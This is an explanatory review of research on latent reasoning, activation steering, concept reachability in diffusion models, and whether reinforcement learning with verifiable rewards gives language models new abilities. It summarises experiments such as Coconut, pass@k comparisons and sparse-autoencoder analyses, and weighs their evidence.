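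In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the outside words came from a second model. The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters, and a copy trained further on mathematics. Both models received the same text at every step. If their most likely next tokens differed, the program used the one from the trained copy. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

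The trained copy supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average response. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, these tokens raised the share of correct answers from 10.0 to 18.4 percent. The copy alone scored 19.3 percent.

Even one forced word may raise a model's score. The trained copy nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2 percent. But forcing "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6 percent, and the base model's score without a forced opening varied from about 8.2 to 10.3 percent between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

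Inserting words the copy used often by a fixed rule made the base model less accurate. The copy wrote "Wait" almost six times per response, usually before checking something. When a program forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it started a new section after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. The benefit of outside words therefore depended on which word was inserted and where, and another model could choose both.

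People still supply goals and facts about their own lives, and they wrote much of the text that models learn from. To test the claim directly, researchers could have people, models and search programs write prompts for the same tasks, then look for regions of the latent space that only the human prompts reach.

### Feeding a state back in

In ordinary generation, a result from a late layer can return to the first layer only as a token. Latent reasoning removes this restriction. The best-known early version is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. With h for the last state after the final normalisation and U for the unembedding, the two kinds of step are:

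ordinary step: next input = embedding of a token chosen from softmax(Uh)

latent step: next input = h

The model takes a fixed number of latent steps after the question, then resumes generating text. Each step sends a result from a late layer through all the layers again, so a chain of dependent computations can grow longer without any written text. The vector h also keeps information that choosing a token would discard, such as how close the second-best token's score was to the best one's.

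There are only countably many ordinary prompts, but a latent step can take any vector in the continuum ℝᵈ as input. By itself, the model still reaches only countably many states, because there are countably many questions and each leads to one fixed sequence of vectors. The question determines the first h, which determines the second, and so on. Latent reasoning lets the model start from vectors that no token supplies, but reaching a continuum of states would require something more, such as random noise added to h.

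A model has to learn to use these inputs. Hao and colleagues began with GPT-2 and training examples that had written reasoning steps. They replaced the first step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning was left. The table shows the accuracy of the main variants on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories.

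| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Latent steps | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Latent steps without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual training, with pause tokens instead of latent steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Gradual training, with nothing in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA came from the gradual training, as the last two rows of the table show. A pause token is the same fixed vector every time and carries no intermediate result, yet pause tokens did almost as well as latent steps. On GSM8k, latent steps beat pause tokens by ten percentage points, which is better evidence that the contents of the vectors matter, but written steps did better still.

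Hao and colleagues also argue that a latent step can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search them in parallel. They tested this by making the model switch to words after one or two latent steps. In one puzzle, the category "lempus" was the most likely continuation after the first step, with a value of 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch, so the first vector had evidently kept that branch open. But the puzzle comes from ProsQA, where pause tokens worked just as well, so the high accuracy there doesn't seem to depend on this kind of search.

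Later work has strengthened these doubts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's latent vectors has little effect on the reasoning that follows, and concludes that they act mainly as placeholders. The vectors also tended to pick up superficial shortcuts in the training data. They lay far from the embeddings of real words, so latent steps do use inputs the vocabulary doesn't supply, but this doesn't show that those inputs are useful. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), on chess, states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "A Causal Case for Weights Over the Scratchpad". If that is right, the training changed the model's map, and the fed-back states contributed little.

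Other designs train the latent steps differently or put the loop elsewhere. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, in which a model with latent steps learns to match the states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. TRAILS's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, a reprint from *Quanta Magazine*, reports on a model with 3.5 billion parameters from Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland. It has eight layers and can repeat the middle four until the state no longer changes much, so 25 repetitions give it the depth of 104 layers. It scored about 28 percent on school mathematics, compared with 4 percent for OLMo-7B, an older model with twice as many parameters. The two models differ in more than the loop, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. This design still takes ordinary tokens as input, so it adds depth without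 opening the input to a continuum.

The main drawback of all these methods is that people can't read the intermediate steps, whereas anyone can check a written chain of reasoning, as Yu and colleagues note. Researchers can recover some of the content, though much less than a written argument would provide. When Hao and colleagues converted the first latent step of a mathematics problem into token probabilities, the most likely tokens often matched intermediate values of the calculation. Training is also slower, because n latent steps require n + 1 sequential passes through the model.

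### How reliably steering works

Steering can reach states that no prompt produces, but a new state is useful only if the model then behaves as intended. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) review earlier findings that steering's success varies widely between concepts, layers and prompt formats, and can fall when the prompts change. They then try to predict when steering will work.

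The study used six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions on personas, truthfulness and safety. It computed a difference-of-means vector v from half of each set and tested the vector on the other half. It measured steerability by how fast the desired answer's logit rises relative to the undesired answer's as the steering strength λ increases.

The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, calculated from the states before any steering:

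SNR = |v|² / (V₊ + V₋)

V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two groups of states, each summed over all coordinates. The ratio is high when the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Across all models and question sets, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58 percent of the variation in steerability.

The estimated direction is less accurate when examples within each group are more spread out. Suppose the true averages of the two groups are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 200. With 100 independent examples per group, the random error in v has a typical length of √(400/100) = 2. This equals the distance between the true averages, so the estimated direction would be about 45 degrees off. If the total variance were 8 per group, it would be only about 11 degrees off.

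Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this explanation with artificial states built from a known direction plus other features. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how well v matched the known direction, and hardly at all with how much the features overlapped. Steering may therefore fail because researchers estimated a direction poorly rather than because the model lacks it.

Part of the main result could simply reflect the length of v. Unless researchers rescale v to a fixed length, a longer v both raises the ratio and moves the state further for each unit of λ. However, a second predictor, the average cosine between v and the differences within individual pairs, doesn't depend on the length of v and did almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 in the six models. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

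Bhattarai and Alhanai studied only one way of finding steering vectors and measured only changes in the logits of given answers. They did not test whether steered models still write fluently, and they note that earlier work found a loss of fluency on unrelated tasks. Their results show how to choose promising vectors, but a vector that reliably raises the logit of one answer may still work poorly for generating a whole text.

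### Where steering succeeds and prompts fail

Image generators allow a cleaner comparison of steering and prompting, because researchers can train one from scratch and know exactly what its training data contained. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a caption. Each training image showed one coloured shape partly covering another, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The set contained 54 combinations with 1,000 images each.

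To steer a model, the researchers kept its weights fixed and trained a vector on images of the desired combination. They added the vector either to the encoded caption or to a middle layer. They measured reachability as the share of generated images that showed the right combination. With the full training set, plain captions and steering through the encoded caption both succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

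The researchers then made individual concepts rarer. Success fell slowly until a concept appeared in about 1 percent of the images, or roughly 540 of 54,000, and then dropped sharply. When no training image had a square in front, captions failed to produce one, but steering through the encoded caption still succeeded more than half the time. The training images did include squares behind other shapes, and steering apparently made use of what the models had learned from them.

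Steering also had limits. The researchers trained some models on captions that left out certain properties, such as the colour of the shape at the back. When captions mentioned fewer than two of the four properties, average success was below 30 percent even with steering. The models often generated the missing properties almost at random. A concept's presence in the training images was therefore not enough to make it reachable.

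Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested plain descriptions and did not search for unusual captions, so some other prompt might have worked. They also derived each steering vector from pictures of the target, which gave it information that the caption lacked. Someone who wants a picture that the model can't produce may have no such pictures to train on. Still, in these experiments, steering got more out of fixed weights than an ordinary description did.

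### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect ones less likely. This improves scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only raises the odds of solutions it could already write.

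The usual way to tell the difference is to allow many attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each try succeeds with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any one try. Its pass@1 is 1 percent, and its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is 92 percent. If training raises the chance per try to 90 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, then averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises to 45 percent and pass@256 falls to 50 percent. The trained model is far more useful, but it can no longer solve the second problem, however many tries it gets.

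*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

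A base model could also reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They add that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries, so the number of tries, k, has to stay realistic.

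The training method helps explain the result. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a common algorithm called GRPO scores each solution against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every solution in the group fails, all rewards and their average are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 percent, about 8 percent of groups contain a correct solution. With a success rate of 0.01 percent, only about 0.08 percent do, so training mostly reinforces what the model already does fairly often.

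*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out a stronger form of the argument, that reinforcement learning can't expand a model's abilities because it never introduces tokens outside the base model's distribution. But softmax gives every token some probability, so no text is outside the distribution, and the same argument would imply that no training of any kind adds an ability. The model also uses the same parameters for different problems, so training on an easier problem can raise the success rate on one where every attempt had failed.

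### Longer training and newer evidence

Some researchers replied that the training in such studies was too short. Cai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and others in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning let models solve more problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but smaller effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's early gains came mostly from putting answers in the format that the grader expected. Over another 2,000 training steps, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30 to 41 percent.

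Du and colleagues also took 29 school mathematics problems that a base model had failed under greedy decoding and a trained version had solved. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29. This is weak evidence that training adds nothing, because the base model already succeeded on an average of 23.5 percent of tries at these problems. At that rate, 64 tries will almost certainly include a success, so harder problems are a better test.

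Cai and colleagues drew 256 solutions per problem to find problems at the edge of what each model could solve. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to 20 of these, and the model learned from them before reinforcement learning began. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than in the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain comes from combining training on the teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning. This agrees with an earlier result from Yue and colleagues, who found that distillation, or training on a stronger model's reasoning, increases the number of problems a model can solve.

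In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the familiar result that ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model's accuracy on a single try but not over many tries. The trained model solved 19.8 percent of the AIME problems with one try, compared with 10.3 percent for the base model, but with 256 tries the two were level, at 61.4 and 61.6 percent. The mixture in which the trained model supplied 4 percent of the tokens reached 67.5 percent. That lead is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. The trained model's choices may therefore be useful on more problems than its own results suggest.

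They also tested whether reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely solutions even more likely. If it did, sampling whole solutions from the base model with their probabilities raised to the fourth power should produce a similar improvement. Across three pairs of models, this recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain on an easier mathematics test, and there was no consistent gain on AIME. The sampling method is approximate, and it often got stuck in repetition on long solutions. Even so, the result suggests that reinforcement learning favours correct solutions over incorrect ones that are equally likely under the base model.

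None of these studies can clearly distinguish a new ability from better odds of success. If a model fails all 256 attempts, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2 percent. Training that raises the rate from 0.01 to 2 percent would look like a new ability at k = 256 and like better odds at k = 100,000. The difference is real for someone who can make only a few hundred attempts. But in the terms used here, the training changed only whether the solution is self-reachable, since its text was already prompt-reachable.

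### A new region or a new map?

In one trivial sense, training takes a model into a new region of its latent space, because almost any change to the weights moves prompts to new points, as it did in the toy model. Even changes that make the model worse do this, as do rotations that leave every output the same.

A more meaningful test gives the trained model's text to the base model. If the base model finds the text ordinary, training has mainly changed which texts are likely. Yue and colleagues did this with perplexity:

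perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over all tokens)

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of one half per token. On two competition problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as the more predictable of its own solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was very likely to generate the trained model's solutions.

That is too strong, because an average can hide a few decisive tokens. Suppose the base model gives 96 percent of the tokens in a solution a probability of 0.9 and the other 4 percent a probability of 0.05. The perplexity is only 1.25, yet the base model would choose each of those less likely tokens only one time in twenty. The experiment with borrowed tokens suggests that such tokens matter. It also shows that the base model, with its weights unchanged, could write the other 96 percent of solutions that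 were often correct, so most of what those solutions needed was already in the base model.

Du and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the states of the base model and all its trained versions, so that each feature had the same direction in every version. A feature created by training should be active only in the trained versions, whereas one that already existed should only become stronger or weaker. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, about ten features accounted for most of the change, which was nearly five times as large at layer 27 as at layer 6. The strengthened features mostly concerned arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step.

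Adding these features to the base model by steering raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers from 5 to 19 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after training. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so steering reproduced the new format rather than better reasoning. The evidence suggests that this short training run slightly adjusted how active existing directions are, rather than creating new ones. Testing whether longer training, which did improve the reasoning, also creates new directions would require the same comparison on later versions of the model.
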